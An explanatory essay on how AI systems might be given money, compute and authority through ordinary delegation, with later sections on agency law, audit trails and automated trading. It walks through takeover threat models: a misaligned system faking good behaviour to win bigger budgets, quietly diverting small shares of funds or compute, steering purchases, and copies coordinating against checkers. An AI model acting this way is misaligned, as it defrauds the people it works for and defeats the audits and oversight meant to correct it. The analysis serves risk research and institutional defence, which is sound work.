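# Money, Authority and Computing Power Handed to AI Systems

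## The argument that AI systems will be given what they would otherwise have to take

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence have often asked how an AI system with harmful goals could get the money, computers and influence needed to do large-scale damage. In most published scenarios, the system steals or earns them. A smaller body of work considers scenarios in which companies and governments hand them over in the course of ordinary business, because AI systems do useful work with them.

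Suppose an AI system needs a million dollars for a purpose its owner would forbid. If it has no money, it must break into somebody's account or run a fraud, get the proceeds past a bank's checks, and keep them hidden while spending them. Any of these steps can fail, and the theft leaves a victim with a reason to complain. Suppose instead that a company has the system spend a million dollars a month on advertising. The system already has working payment credentials, and both the bank and the company expect the payments. It still has to divert some of the money to the forbidden purpose without anyone noticing. That may also be hard, but it is a different problem from theft, and different people are responsible for catching it.

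A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools, such as making a payment or running an experiment. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf someone or something acts, and the delegate is whoever or whatever does the acting. (Lawyers and economists call the delegate an "agent", which is easily confused with "AI agent".) A delegated resource is money, authority or computing capacity that belongs to the principal but that the delegate may use. Computing capacity, or compute, is measured in chips, chip-hours or the price of running a model. An accumulation threat model is an account of how a misaligned AI could gather enough resources to threaten human control. The argument in this section is a proposal to change the part of that account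 that explains where the resources come from.

### Five premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Delegation pays. A company that lets an AI system spend money, place orders or run computers gets the work done faster or more cheaply than one that keeps a person at every step.
2. Competitors copy it. Once some companies gain from delegating, others do the same or lose ground.
3. Authority widens as trust grows. After a stretch of good performance, principals raise spending limits and drop reviews.
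4. A misaligned system can behave well until it holds enough to act on its own ends with a fair chance of success.
5. Delegated resources can serve those ends, even though they belong to someone else.

If all five hold, and some of the AI systems in use are misaligned, a misaligned AI could gain control of enough resources to be a threat without having taken anything.

The economic reasons for delegating to AI systems are the same as those for automation in general. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, observed that employers replace workers when a machine costs less than a salary, works faster or makes fewer errors. He argued that this is likely to continue because, as machines take over routine tasks, the remaining work requires flexibility, which increases the incentive to build flexible AI systems and turn control over to them.

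The fullest treatment of competition is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith described a loop in which one developer or user accepts more risk to keep its position, its rivals respond by doing the same, and everyone must either follow or drop out. In his thought experiment, scientists breed chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or business strategies in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of either. Even people who knew this would struggle to leave the chimpanzees in the laboratory during a pandemic, and those who refused to use them would lose elections and markets to those who did. Carlsmith said that such loops are possible but not certain. Drug companies also race to be first, but regulation and legal liability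 have kept their safety standards from collapsing.

Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity, but notes in passing that it is often a series of decisions that each give the system somewhat more influence, which fits the premise about widening authority. For example, someone might set a system's spending limit at $500, see three months of sensible purchases, and raise it to $5,000. The decision is reasonable on the evidence available, but the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to doubt how much such evidence is worth. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he pointed out that if people give influence to systems that seem straightforward, then seeming straightforward becomes the best strategy for any system that seeks influence. A misaligned system that is good at its job would therefore be expected to build up the same record of good purchases as an aligned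 one.

The claims about profit, imitation and widening authority are empirical, and anyone with access to the budgets, contracts and permission settings of companies and governments can check them. Whether delegated resources are of much use to a misaligned AI is also mostly an empirical matter. It depends on how quickly and completely the principal can take a resource back (its revocability) and on the rules or technical limits on its use (its purpose restrictions). The premise about good behaviour combines a claim about capability with an assumption about motive. Experiments can test whether a system is able to behave well while people watch it. The premise also assumes that the system would do so in order to get more later, which presupposes goals that reach well beyond its current task.

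Two lines of reasoning support the assumption. The first, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, is that money, compute and influence help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals might all seek them. The second is that training might select for systems that seek influence. Developers keep the versions of a model that score well, and Christiano observed that a version seeking influence would score well too, because good scores are a way of getting influence. He did not know how often training would produce such a version. He also gave a reason to worry less, which is that developers build capable systems by modifying less capable ones a little at a time, and a system may settle into roughly the intended behaviour before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its scores.

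How far a system's goals reach matters a good deal to this argument. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales compares two goals that a stock-trading system might have. It might aim to give advice, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade, or it might aim to make as much money as possible, with no constraint on when or how. Only the open-ended goal gives the system a reason to build up trust now so that it will be given a larger budget next year. Bales regards it as an open question whether AI systems will develop such goals, and guesses that they will not seek power insatiably. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, likewise presents dangerous power-seeking as likely only under certain assumptions. The argument about delegation does not settle whether AI systems will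 seek power. Someone who gives misaligned AI no probability can ignore it, but for anyone else it makes one of the harder steps in the older scenarios look easier.

### Diversion and steering

A misaligned AI system that has been given resources could use them for its own ends with or without breaking the terms on which it holds them. The two cases call for different evidence and different defences, but the literature tends not to distinguish them.

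Diversion is the use of a delegated resource for a purpose the principal did not authorise. The advertising system in the opening example would divert money if it paid an invoice from a shell company that had placed no advertisements. Christiano describes an automated corporation that may "take the money and run". Compute can also be diverted. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, describes AI systems that exploit security holes in their company's servers so that staff see them working on profitable projects while they use the machines for something else.

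Steering means making choices that stay within the authority granted but serve the delegate's own ends. Suppose the advertising system must choose each month between three sellers whose offers fall within two per cent of one another. Any of the three is a defensible choice. If the system picks the same seller every time, that seller receives $12 million over a year, and the company overpays by at most about $20,000 a month, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in results. The system has not falsified an invoice or exceeded a limit. The seller might be a firm that runs its own operations on copies of the same AI model, or one that gives AI systems unusual freedom. The misaligned system gains less than it would from holding the $12 million itself, because the money belongs to the seller and helps the system only so far as the seller's growth does.

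Advice can steer too. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, imagined an AI system that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. The system has no budget and no signing authority, and it controls the company anyway. In one of his scenarios Google follows such an adviser into increasingly questionable decisions that add to its power, until society can no longer stop it. (That scenario does not stay lawful in spirit for long, since code from the adviser also sabotages other people's AI projects.)

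The line between diversion and steering depends on how the principal worded the grant. A payment to a consultancy is diversion if the instructions are to buy search advertising from approved sellers, but it may be within the rules if they are to spend the budget on whatever raises sales. Under loose wording, an auditor could therefore only suspect misuse that stricter wording would have let them prove.

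Steering is also weak evidence of misalignment when somebody finds it. A model might favour one supplier because its training data contained more praise for that supplier, or because the supplier's website is easier for software to read. Christiano makes a similar point about automated systems in general, that no clean line separates a system whose measurable target has diverged from what people wanted and a system that is not pursuing the target at all. A company that discovers a skewed pattern of purchases will have a reason to correct it but will not know what caused it.

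### Where the argument comes from

Sotala's 2016 post is an early source for the general idea. It draws on Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 academic survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the things people can.) The post lists four ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity, three of them sudden. In the fourth, society gives more and more responsibility to systems that begin as simple tools and improve with each upgrade, until AI controls large parts of society and "it might not remain docile forever". This scenario covers the profit in delegating to AI and the widening of its authority, but it contains at most a hint that an AI might behave well as a strategy.

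Two years later, in February 2018, Sotala stated the argument outright. He wrote that in the usual scenario, developers want to keep an AGI confined and the AGI wants to get out, so it has difficulty acquiring resources because it must do so either under supervision or on the run. But its creators might instead release it voluntarily, or even put it in charge of a major corporation and let it use the corporation's resources as it liked. He gave five reasons people might do so: economic benefit and competitive pressure; criminal or terrorist aims; ethical conviction; confidence in the system's safety; and desperate circumstances. Sotala had in mind an AI running a whole company, though. The everyday version, in which thousands of companies each grant a modest budget, took longer to become clear.

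Later writers cite Christiano's 2019 essay most readily. He begins by rejecting the idea of a malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. In the second half of the essay, influence-seeking systems at first gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. They provide services that make money for themselves and their owners, or give policy advice good enough that people consult them more widely. They stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. The essay contains all the premises in some form. It also includes steering, since Christiano allows for "bloodless revolutions" in which the systems operate legally. But he writes about influence as a whole and never examines whether holding someone else's money is as good as having one's own. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he described the endpoint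 as a workforce of 100 billion AI "employees", to whom people have delegated so much that they cannot reverse it.

Carlsmith's report of the same year sets out six premises, from the feasibility of powerful AI systems that plan to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He put the probability that all six would hold by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and revised that to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He covers several steps of the argument, including the pull towards deployment and a system's incentive to behave well before and after it, but keeps the older account of where the resources come from. He lists stealing, investing, selling products and services, and gaining influence over wealthy actors as ways a misaligned system could get financial resources. He does not list a budget from an employer, though his remark that the sum depends on the system's "starting position" may cover it.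 For compute he mentions hacking, buying, renting and manufacturing.

Karnofsky comes closer to this argument. He expects humans to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. He assumes that training the first AI system with human-level skills takes about 10^30 operations, and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. The hardware used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for about a year each. The developer would start those copies itself, for commercial reasons. But Karnofsky does not think the systems could take over with only what they are given. They would still need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property under their own control where no one can switch the servers off. To get it, they would recruit human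 allies, deceive people or send money to outside accounts.

Bales mentions the idea only briefly in his paper, as one of three reasons why some people take successful power-seeking by AI seriously. The reasons are how many AI systems there will be, how capable they will be, and the fact that "we'll have handed these systems a great deal of power". He then assumes that AI systems do acquire power and asks whether humans must lose power as a result.

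A related literature drops the assumption about motive. In the best-known example, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) share the premises about profit and competition but do not assume that a system behaves well in order to betray people later. They hold that humans could lose influence over their own societies without any coordinated power-seeking by AI, simply because machines become the more competitive choice for labour, decisions and even companionship. The essay *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits them with introducing the concept of gradual disempowerment as a contrast to sudden loss of control, although Eisenpress (2024) had already used the phrase in the title *Gradual AI Disempowerment*. The 2026 essay is a critique, and it identifies a common assumption in the gradual scenarios that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. The argument about delegation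 depends less heavily on this assumption, because companies can give large budgets to the AI systems they have now. It still relies on continued progress when it supposes a system that can keep up good behaviour for months for the sake of a distant aim.

### What it would change

In Carlsmith's example of an easy catch, a laboratory notices its AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. The attempt is a useful warning because the system had no legitimate reason to open a wallet. An AI agent that manages a company's payments uses wallets and bank accounts as part of its job, so opening one would not be a warning sign. The signs to look for would be less obvious, such as approval limits that keep rising, reviews that nobody performs any longer, or a growing share of purchases going to one seller, and most of these also appear when an automation project is succeeding.

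A system that starts with nothing needs time to gather resources, and someone may notice while it does. If principals hand over those resources, perhaps over years, a very large misuse could soon follow the first one. Christiano thought that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response. Sotala's work gives some reason to think otherwise. Where several misaligned systems exist, each has a reason to act before a rival does, even at poor odds, because waiting may make the odds worse. That would produce early, clumsy attempts. Slow adoption also helps, because budgets and spending limits leave records that people can examine while the sums are still small.

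The biggest change is in which institutions are likely to notice a problem. In the older scenarios, these are computer security teams, bank fraud departments and the police, who look for intruders and false identities. A delegated payment involves neither, so the people who might notice are finance departments, procurement officers, internal auditors and, for governments, public audit offices. Their tools suit the problem fairly well. An audit trail lets someone else reconstruct who decided what, when and on what grounds. Segregation of duties is the accounting rule that no single party may request, approve, execute and record the same transaction. But accountants developed these tools with human employees in mind, and few auditors know much about how AI models behave. AI developers know more but generally do not see their customers' ledgers. The relevant knowledge is therefore likely to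 be split between organisations that have no obvious reason to contact each other.

### Objections and replies

The AI systems held by different companies and governments will have different goals, so they might compete with and expose one another, as rival firms report each other's misconduct. Bales takes this possibility seriously and says that humans could ally with some AI systems against others if no single system dominates. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power helps only if the AI systems are balanced against each other. If their goals collectively differ from human goals and they are willing to coordinate, their combined power relative to humanity's is what matters. Christiano adds that the systems people use to detect influence-seeking would themselves have to be automated, and so would be open to the same problem.

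Much of this depends on whether AI systems would coordinate, which neither Karnofsky nor anyone else has shown to be likely. Bales says this depends on, among other things, whether AI systems can reason well enough to cooperate, whether humans have something better to offer, and whether AI systems have better ways of making deals with one another than with people. A narrower version of the question arises in ordinary delegation, when one AI system makes a company's purchases and another checks them. If the two are copies of one model, their independence is doubtful, and Carlsmith notes that copies may coordinate much more effectively than human groups do. If they come from different developers, the objection has some force, at least against diversion, because a checking system can compare a payment with a rule. Steering is harder to catch, because the checker must judge whether a permitted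 choice was the best one, and an honest checker may disagree with an honest buyer.

Another objection is that misaligned AI systems will hold resources but would not use them for anything like a takeover. Bales compares such systems to nations, which sometimes go to war for what another country produces but often find trade cheaper and safer. An AI system that used force would invite retaliation, including from any AI systems still on the human side, so it might do better to buy what it wants. Bales partly answers this objection himself by noting that peaceful means can also disempower people. Critics have made this charge against the international lending institutions that the United States backs and against China's Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure investment.

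The objection also assumes that the AI system is trading with its own property, when a delegate trades with the principal's. If a delegate diverts a company's dollar, the company no longer has it. This holds even though Bales is right that one party's gain in ability need not be another's loss, since someone who invents a mining technique can leave everybody with more metal. The principal may lose little from steering, as in the case of the three sellers, and that would make steering sustainable. The objection does lower the stakes, because it makes a long period of quiet, lawful self-dealing more plausible relative to a sudden seizure of power, and some readers will find that much less frightening.

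Bales raises a related difficulty, which is that the danger may exist only within a certain range of capabilities. Writing about power over people, he suggests that AI systems might have to be strong enough to acquire it but weak enough to still need human labour or fear human resistance. A similar range applies to delegated money. Nobody gives a large budget to an incompetent system, and a vastly superhuman one might not need an employer's budget, so the argument applies mainly to systems in between.

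The objection most relevant to practice is that institutions can withhold authority. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI systems will have to prove reliable in less critical decisions long before anyone lets them make consequential ones. Carlsmith raises a similar objection to his own argument. If engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, he writes, people would avoid flying rather than crash constantly. Failures are also expensive for those who cause them, and he cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion in direct costs.

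He replies that this pressure removes systems that misbehave visibly, but not a useful system that passes its tests and would act differently in circumstances the tests left out. Under the premise about good behaviour, a misaligned system could get through a probation period in low-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem to be dealt with during development and after release. The two camps perhaps disagree mainly about whether engineers can solve it in time, and the economics of delegation cannot settle that question.

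Even when people recognise a danger, they may not act on it together. Carlsmith points to climate change. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem is still growing. His counterexamples include the retreat from nuclear power in some countries and the general refusal to clone human beings. AI might itself help people to coordinate. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* treats this as an open empirical question, and asks whether states in an arms race would find it easier to stop if each had an AI diplomat, or whether the diplomats would still fail to agree, only in more sophisticated ways.

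Withholding authority from an AI system looks quite feasible for a single company with a single budget. A tighter limit is somewhat less convenient, but the company bears much of the loss if something goes wrong. Withholding authority is harder when the harm comes from many modest grants combined, because each company may correctly judge that its own grant adds almost nothing to the danger, and no company's limit applies to the total.

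## How control of someone else's money differs from owning it

Someone who owns a million dollars can spend it on anything lawful, or leave it untouched for ten years, without explaining the choice to anyone. A purchasing manager with a million-dollar budget can use it only for certain kinds of purchase, the accounts record every payment, and the employer can cancel the budget tomorrow. Delegated resources differ from owned ones because they are restricted to a purpose, leave an audit trail and can be revoked. How well these three limits work determines how much a misaligned AI gains when a company gives it a budget.

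No AI system legally owns anything today. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal industry group, published a statement on English law. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. Something without legal personality cannot hold property either. An AI system's "owned" resources are therefore those that only it or a human accomplice controls, such as cryptocurrency to which nobody else has the key. An AI system has less freedom in using delegated money, but can spend it more easily because sellers and banks know that a real company stands behind it.

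### Why a delegate's deal binds the principal

Suppose a company tells its buyer never to sign an order above $50,000, and he signs one for $80,000. Whether the company has to pay depends largely on what the seller could reasonably believe about the buyer's authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), drawn from an influential summary of US case law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. A delegate has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the principal (here, the company) has communicated, that the principal wants him to take the action. He has apparent authority if the other party reasonably believes he may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

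The buyer knew the limit, so he had no actual authority to exceed it. But if the company made him head of purchasing and has honoured his orders for years, the seller may well have reasonably believed that he could sign. If so, the company must pay, and can pursue the buyer for exceeding his authority. This is harsh on the company, but it chose the buyer and could have told the seller about the limit. Sellers cannot usually see a customer's internal rules, and if they had to check them before every sale, delegation would be much less useful.

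AI agents fit awkwardly into this body of law, which describes a relationship between persons in which the delegate consents to act. Legislators have mostly reached the same result by treating software as a tool of its user. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) explains that under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" made it, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Massachusetts law states more directly, in the Legislature's *Section 14*, that two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed its terms. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, contains the same rule. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* concludes that the user appears to be responsible by default under that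 act. One of its examples is a shopper who asks for running shoes under $100 and whose AI tool buys a pair for £250.

The United Nations trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), offers national legislatures a model law with a similar rule. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide describes such systems as tools with no independent will. An optional article limits the rule where the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A seller could therefore lose a sale by accepting an absurd order from a malfunctioning program, but would probably keep it if the order was plausible though unauthorised.

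Courts and legislators have also resisted the idea that an AI system is responsible for the harm it does. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* now bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, though defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that other people were at fault. Few US laws or judgments mention AI agents, so much of this remains unsettled, but Baker McKenzie expects that the people and companies behind them will generally be held accountable.

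These rules give a company good reason to watch its AI agents, since it will usually pay for what they do. They also make delegated authority more useful to a misaligned system, because a seller can deal with it without asking whether anybody approved the order. A human buyer owes the company loyalty, and if he uses its property for his own purposes, he risks dismissal, a lawsuit and perhaps prison. An AI system faces none of these penalties, so the law doesn't deter it as it would a human. The company can still sue the developer or whoever received the money, if it can find them.

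### Taking a resource back

A principal can end a delegate's actual authority at almost any time, even after promising not to. The main exceptions are powers that secure a debt or similar obligation, and certain shareholder proxies. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the revocation takes effect once the delegate has notice of it. Apparent authority can last longer, because it ends only when outsiders can no longer reasonably believe that the delegate still acts for the principal. If a company cancels its AI agent's payment card on Monday but forgets its account on a supplier's ordering site, the company may still have to pay for what the agent orders there on Tuesday.

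Revoking a delegate's authority stops only future spending, so its value depends on how quickly the delegate can spend. An AI agent with a limit of $10 million a month and no daily limit might commit the whole sum within minutes, too fast for a company that needs an hour to cancel the agent's credentials. With a daily limit of $400,000, the agent could spend at most $400,000 in that hour, or $800,000 if the hour spanned midnight.

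The owner may also have to stop more than one delegate. In agency law, a delegate may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. But an AI agent that can create logins might share its access with other AI agents even if nobody authorised it, and cancelling the first agent's login would leave the others working.

Revoking delegated authority can also be very difficult commercially, even when it is legally simple. A retailer can switch off its purchasing system in an afternoon, but if it no longer employs anyone who knows its suppliers, it may struggle to fill its shelves. Such dependence tends to grow when delegation goes well, and agency law does not prevent it.

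Someone other than the principal can also cut off an agent's access. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which a large online marketplace sued the developer of an AI agent that shopped through customers' accounts. The trial court granted a preliminary injunction and, at that stage, rejected the argument that users' permission to be on the site necessarily extended to the agent. The injunction is on hold pending an appeal.

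### Restricting what the money is for

US appropriations law, which governs how federal agencies spend the money Congress gives them, is a good model of a purpose restriction. The standard guide is *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2017), published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Spending is lawful only if Congress has authorised its purpose, the agency commits the money within the time allowed, and the sum is within the amount Congress set. The purpose rule has been in statute since 1809.

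An agency may not spend money on a purpose it wasn't given for, even if doing so would save money. The Federal Aviation Administration could build its own access roads, but in 1960 it could not contribute to improving county roads instead, although that would have been much cheaper. An agency given money to replace roads damaged by a dam project could not use it to widen them. An agency also may not use a contract to buy indirectly what it could not buy directly, or charge a payment to the wrong account and correct the entry later.

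A company could write an AI agent's budget in the same form, for example up to $3 million for search advertising, to be committed by the end of June. A payment that violates the limits on amount, purpose or time is diversion, and an auditor can establish this without knowing the system's goals.

But no legislature can list every purchase in advance. An appropriation for a given object also covers expenses that are necessary or incidental to it, unless the law forbids them or another appropriation provides for them. GAO traces this doctrine to an early ruling and quotes a 1927 version of it. The spending must have a reasonable and logical connection to the appropriation, which leaves agencies some discretion. The limits of that discretion can be contentious. In 2014, GAO decided that the Commerce Department could not buy disposable cups and plates for its staff, and a union asked GAO to reconsider.

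An agent with discretion over how to spend a principal's money can use it to serve someone else's interests. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user wants an item for less than $500. The user's AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is for the right purpose and within the spending limit. A human delegate who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, but the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. In this example the agent serves its provider's interests, but a misaligned AI could use the same discretion to serve its own. Muruaga acknowledges in *Bounded Agents* (2026) that limits on what an AI agent may do cannot ensure that a permitted action is the right one. A principal could remove the discretion by naming the seller and the price, but would then have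 little reason to delegate the choice.

### What a record can and cannot show

An audit trail makes it harder to hide a diversion and easier to trace the money afterwards. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, divide the evidence into records of why an action was allowed (the delegate's identity, its mandate, the limits and approvals in force) and records of what happened next (the payment, the delivery, the accounting entry). A company needs both kinds to prove that someone authorised a payment and that the goods arrived.

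Gong and colleagues point out that a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to resist tampering, can prove that a payment settled but not that the person who approved it understood it. A complete log of one system also does not rule out payments made outside it. The AI agent's own explanation of a purchase is weak evidence too, since a misaligned system could write a plausible one. Gong and colleagues give that explanation no authority and rely instead on a reason code from a separate control program.

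Somebody also has to read the record. If an AI agent places 20,000 orders a month and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the review takes about 1,670 hours a month, which is full-time work for ten people.

### The right to overrule

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a principal who keeps every legal power may still control little. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one to a superior, who may also investigate. The superior has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she chooses the project she likes best. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, because choosing blindly could be much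 worse.

The subordinate gets his way with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior is informed and *e* the probability that the subordinate is, even though he has no right to decide. Suppose a finance director properly investigates one purchase in ten, and her AI agent is well informed about 95 per cent of them. The agent decides 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, of purchases. The director decides 10 per cent, and in the remaining 4.5 per cent neither is informed, so nobody buys anything.

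The director's inattention may be quite sensible. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to her of her preferred option, *α* is the fraction of *B* she can expect when the subordinate gets his preferred option instead, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. If *α* is 0.98, the difference in preferences costs her about 1.7 per cent of *B* on average (0.855 × 0.02). Checking more purchases would recover some of that, but would take time she could spend on something else.

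Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload, urgent decisions and a superior's reputation for not interfering. An AI agent that makes many decisions quickly is likely to produce the first two. One of the main reasons they give for leaving a subordinate alone is that people investigate less thoroughly when they expect to be overruled, but this seems less relevant to software. A principal can also use its own software to investigate more purchases at a lower cost than hiring reviewers.

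The model treats *α*, the overlap between the two parties' interests, as fixed, and approving without information makes sense only while *α* is high enough. A misaligned AI that built a good record to gain a larger budget would appear to have a high *α* until it stopped behaving well.

### How much could go missing

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the sums involved:

amount diverted = flow per period × share diverted × periods until discovery − amount recovered

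Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend $10 million a month, the agent diverts 0.5 per cent of it, and someone notices after 12 months. The company would lose $10 million × 0.005 × 12, or $600,000, before recovering any of the money. All three inputs are assumptions, although investigators have measured how long frauds by human employees last.

The share diverted probably affects the time until discovery. Diverting 6 per cent for one month also yields $600,000 but is presumably easier to notice, so a patient system would take a small share. It would also gain more if the budget grew. If the monthly budget starts at $10 million and rises by 10 per cent each month, the same 0.5 per cent yields about $1.07 million over the year.

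A system that cared only about the next few hours might instead try to take the full $10 million at once. That would be more than it would get by diverting money slowly for many years, but the company would probably notice immediately and might get much of it back.

Neither $600,000 nor $10 million would threaten human control. A thousand companies that each lost $600,000 to copies of the same model would lose $600 million between them, which is a more serious sum. But the copies would face a thousand sets of auditors, and one discovery could alert the other companies. The formula does not capture steering well, because the company gets roughly what it paid for. There may be nothing to recover, and the company may never discover the steering.

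For compute, the last term is zero because nobody can return used chip-hours. Suppose the $10 million a month buys 5 million chip-hours at an assumed price of $2 each. Diverting 0.5 per cent gives the system 25,000 chip-hours a month, equivalent to about 34 chips running day and night. Over the year, that is 300,000 chip-hours, worth $600,000. If the company had lost $600,000 in cash and traced $400,000 of it, the net diversion would be $200,000. With compute it stays at $600,000, even if a court awards the company damages. Whatever the system computed remains usable until someone finds and deletes it.

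Diverted compute is in some ways less useful to an AI system than diverted money. The system cannot save unused chip-hours for later, and it has to work on machines that the company can switch off. But if it uses chips that would otherwise have been idle, the company loses little and may take longer to notice.

### Five questions about any delegation

The size of the risk depends on the facts of each grant, and outsiders can often find out at least some of them.

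1. How much has the principal delegated? This includes the flow per month or year and the largest sum the AI system could commit before anyone stopped it.
2. Which decision has it delegated? A system that carries out purchases a person has chosen controls less than one that chooses the seller.
3. For what purpose may the system use the resource, and how narrowly is that purpose worded?
4. How fast can the principal revoke the grant? The answer should count the time needed to replace the system's work as well as the time needed to cancel its access.
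5. Who can see the record? A log that only the operating team reads offers less protection than one that an independent auditor can check against deliveries and bank statements.

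## Trading and investment capital already run by machines

Financial firms have let software commit their money for decades, so trading provides the longest record of delegating to machines. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides some or all of the details of a buy or sell order and sends it to the market without a person's approval. Most of these programs are not AI agents, and many use no machine learning, but they still show how much authority firms grant to software that handles money well, what limits firms set, and how those limits can fail.

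### What each kind of program decides

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 500,000 shares in a company. A single large order would push the price up, so the fund's trader gives the order to an execution algorithm, which splits it into many small orders over the day. The algorithm chooses the timing, size and destination of each small order, while the fund chooses the company and the total number of shares.

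Some of those shares may come from a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell and earns the difference between its two prices. Its software sets those prices and so controls how much of its own capital the firm risks from moment to moment, within limits that people set. *Algos Are 'Dominating' Buy-Side Currency Trading, Report Says* (Johnson, 2026) describes the spread of specialist trading firms in the currency market, which turns over $9.5 trillion a day. About a quarter of investors' trading desks use or plan to use firms such as XTX and Citadel Securities instead of relying only on banks.

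In a systematic fund, a model picks the investments and the size of each position, while people choose the data, the model and the risk limits. Automated advisers for households, often called robo-advisers, usually have less discretion. A customer answers questions about her savings and tolerance for losses, and the program assigns her a mix of funds from the firm's menu. It then buys and sells to keep the mix on target.

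An AI agent built on a language model can work from an instruction in ordinary words, such as "build a portfolio of semiconductor companies and keep it up to date". It has to decide what counts as a semiconductor company, which ones to buy and when to replace them. Older trading programs don't have to interpret instructions like this because they follow rules or models that somebody specified in advance.

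### How much trading is automated

WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* puts high-frequency trading, the fastest kind of automated trading, at just over half of US share trading and 24 to 43 per cent of Europe's. The European range is old. The EU markets regulator calculated the same range from a sample of 100 stocks in May 2013, according to *ESMA* (2014), a note by the law firm CMS. The US figure may also be out of date.

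The research firm Coalition Greenwich found that, going into 2026, institutional share traders ran nearly 40 per cent of their business through execution algorithms. It also found that 36 per cent of trading desks used "algo wheels", which automatically choose the broker or algorithm for each order. Hedge funds rely on algorithms more heavily, and Cocksedge's *Beyond the Data* reports a 2025 survey in which about 63 per cent of respondents used them for more than half of their trading.

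India's National Stock Exchange publishes more direct figures. TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026) reports that computers placed at the exchange itself accounted for a record 43.4 per cent of share turnover in the financial year that began in April. This arrangement mainly benefits fast trading programs. Mampatta's *On the way out?* (2026) reports that systems led by human dealers fell from more than 60 per cent of turnover to about 25 per cent in eleven years, although some of that business presumably went to people trading on their phones.

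These figures fit the premise that competitors copy profitable delegation, as does a finding by India's securities regulator. Outlook Money's *Nearly 88 of retail derivatives traders incur losses even as participation cools* reports that, among foreign investors and firms trading derivatives with their own money, those using algorithms took 99 per cent of the profits. This does not prove that automation caused the profits, since the firms with the most capital and the best staff are probably also the most likely to automate.

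Trading volume is a poor measure of how much capital software controls. A market maker that buys and then sells $10 million of shares twenty times a day generates $400 million of turnover from $10 million of capital, and may end the day holding no shares.

The value of assets managed with AI is a poor guide to how much software decides. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, says that systematic trading firms and large asset managers were early adopters of machine learning, and that several institutions use AI to support robo-advice. Its overview of AI uses in finance gives no total for the assets involved. Any such total would be hard to interpret, because a manager who reads an AI summary of company earnings calls and then picks every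 share herself could truthfully say that she manages her whole fund with AI.

The value of assets under robo-advice also overstates how much the programs decide. Suppose a customer has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 10 per cent. To restore the 60:40 mix, the program sells $2,400 of shares and buys bonds. The firm counts all $106,000 as assets under automated management, but the program has made one small trade, and a fixed rule determined its size. Its larger decision was to assign the customer a 60:40 mix, which she could have refused.

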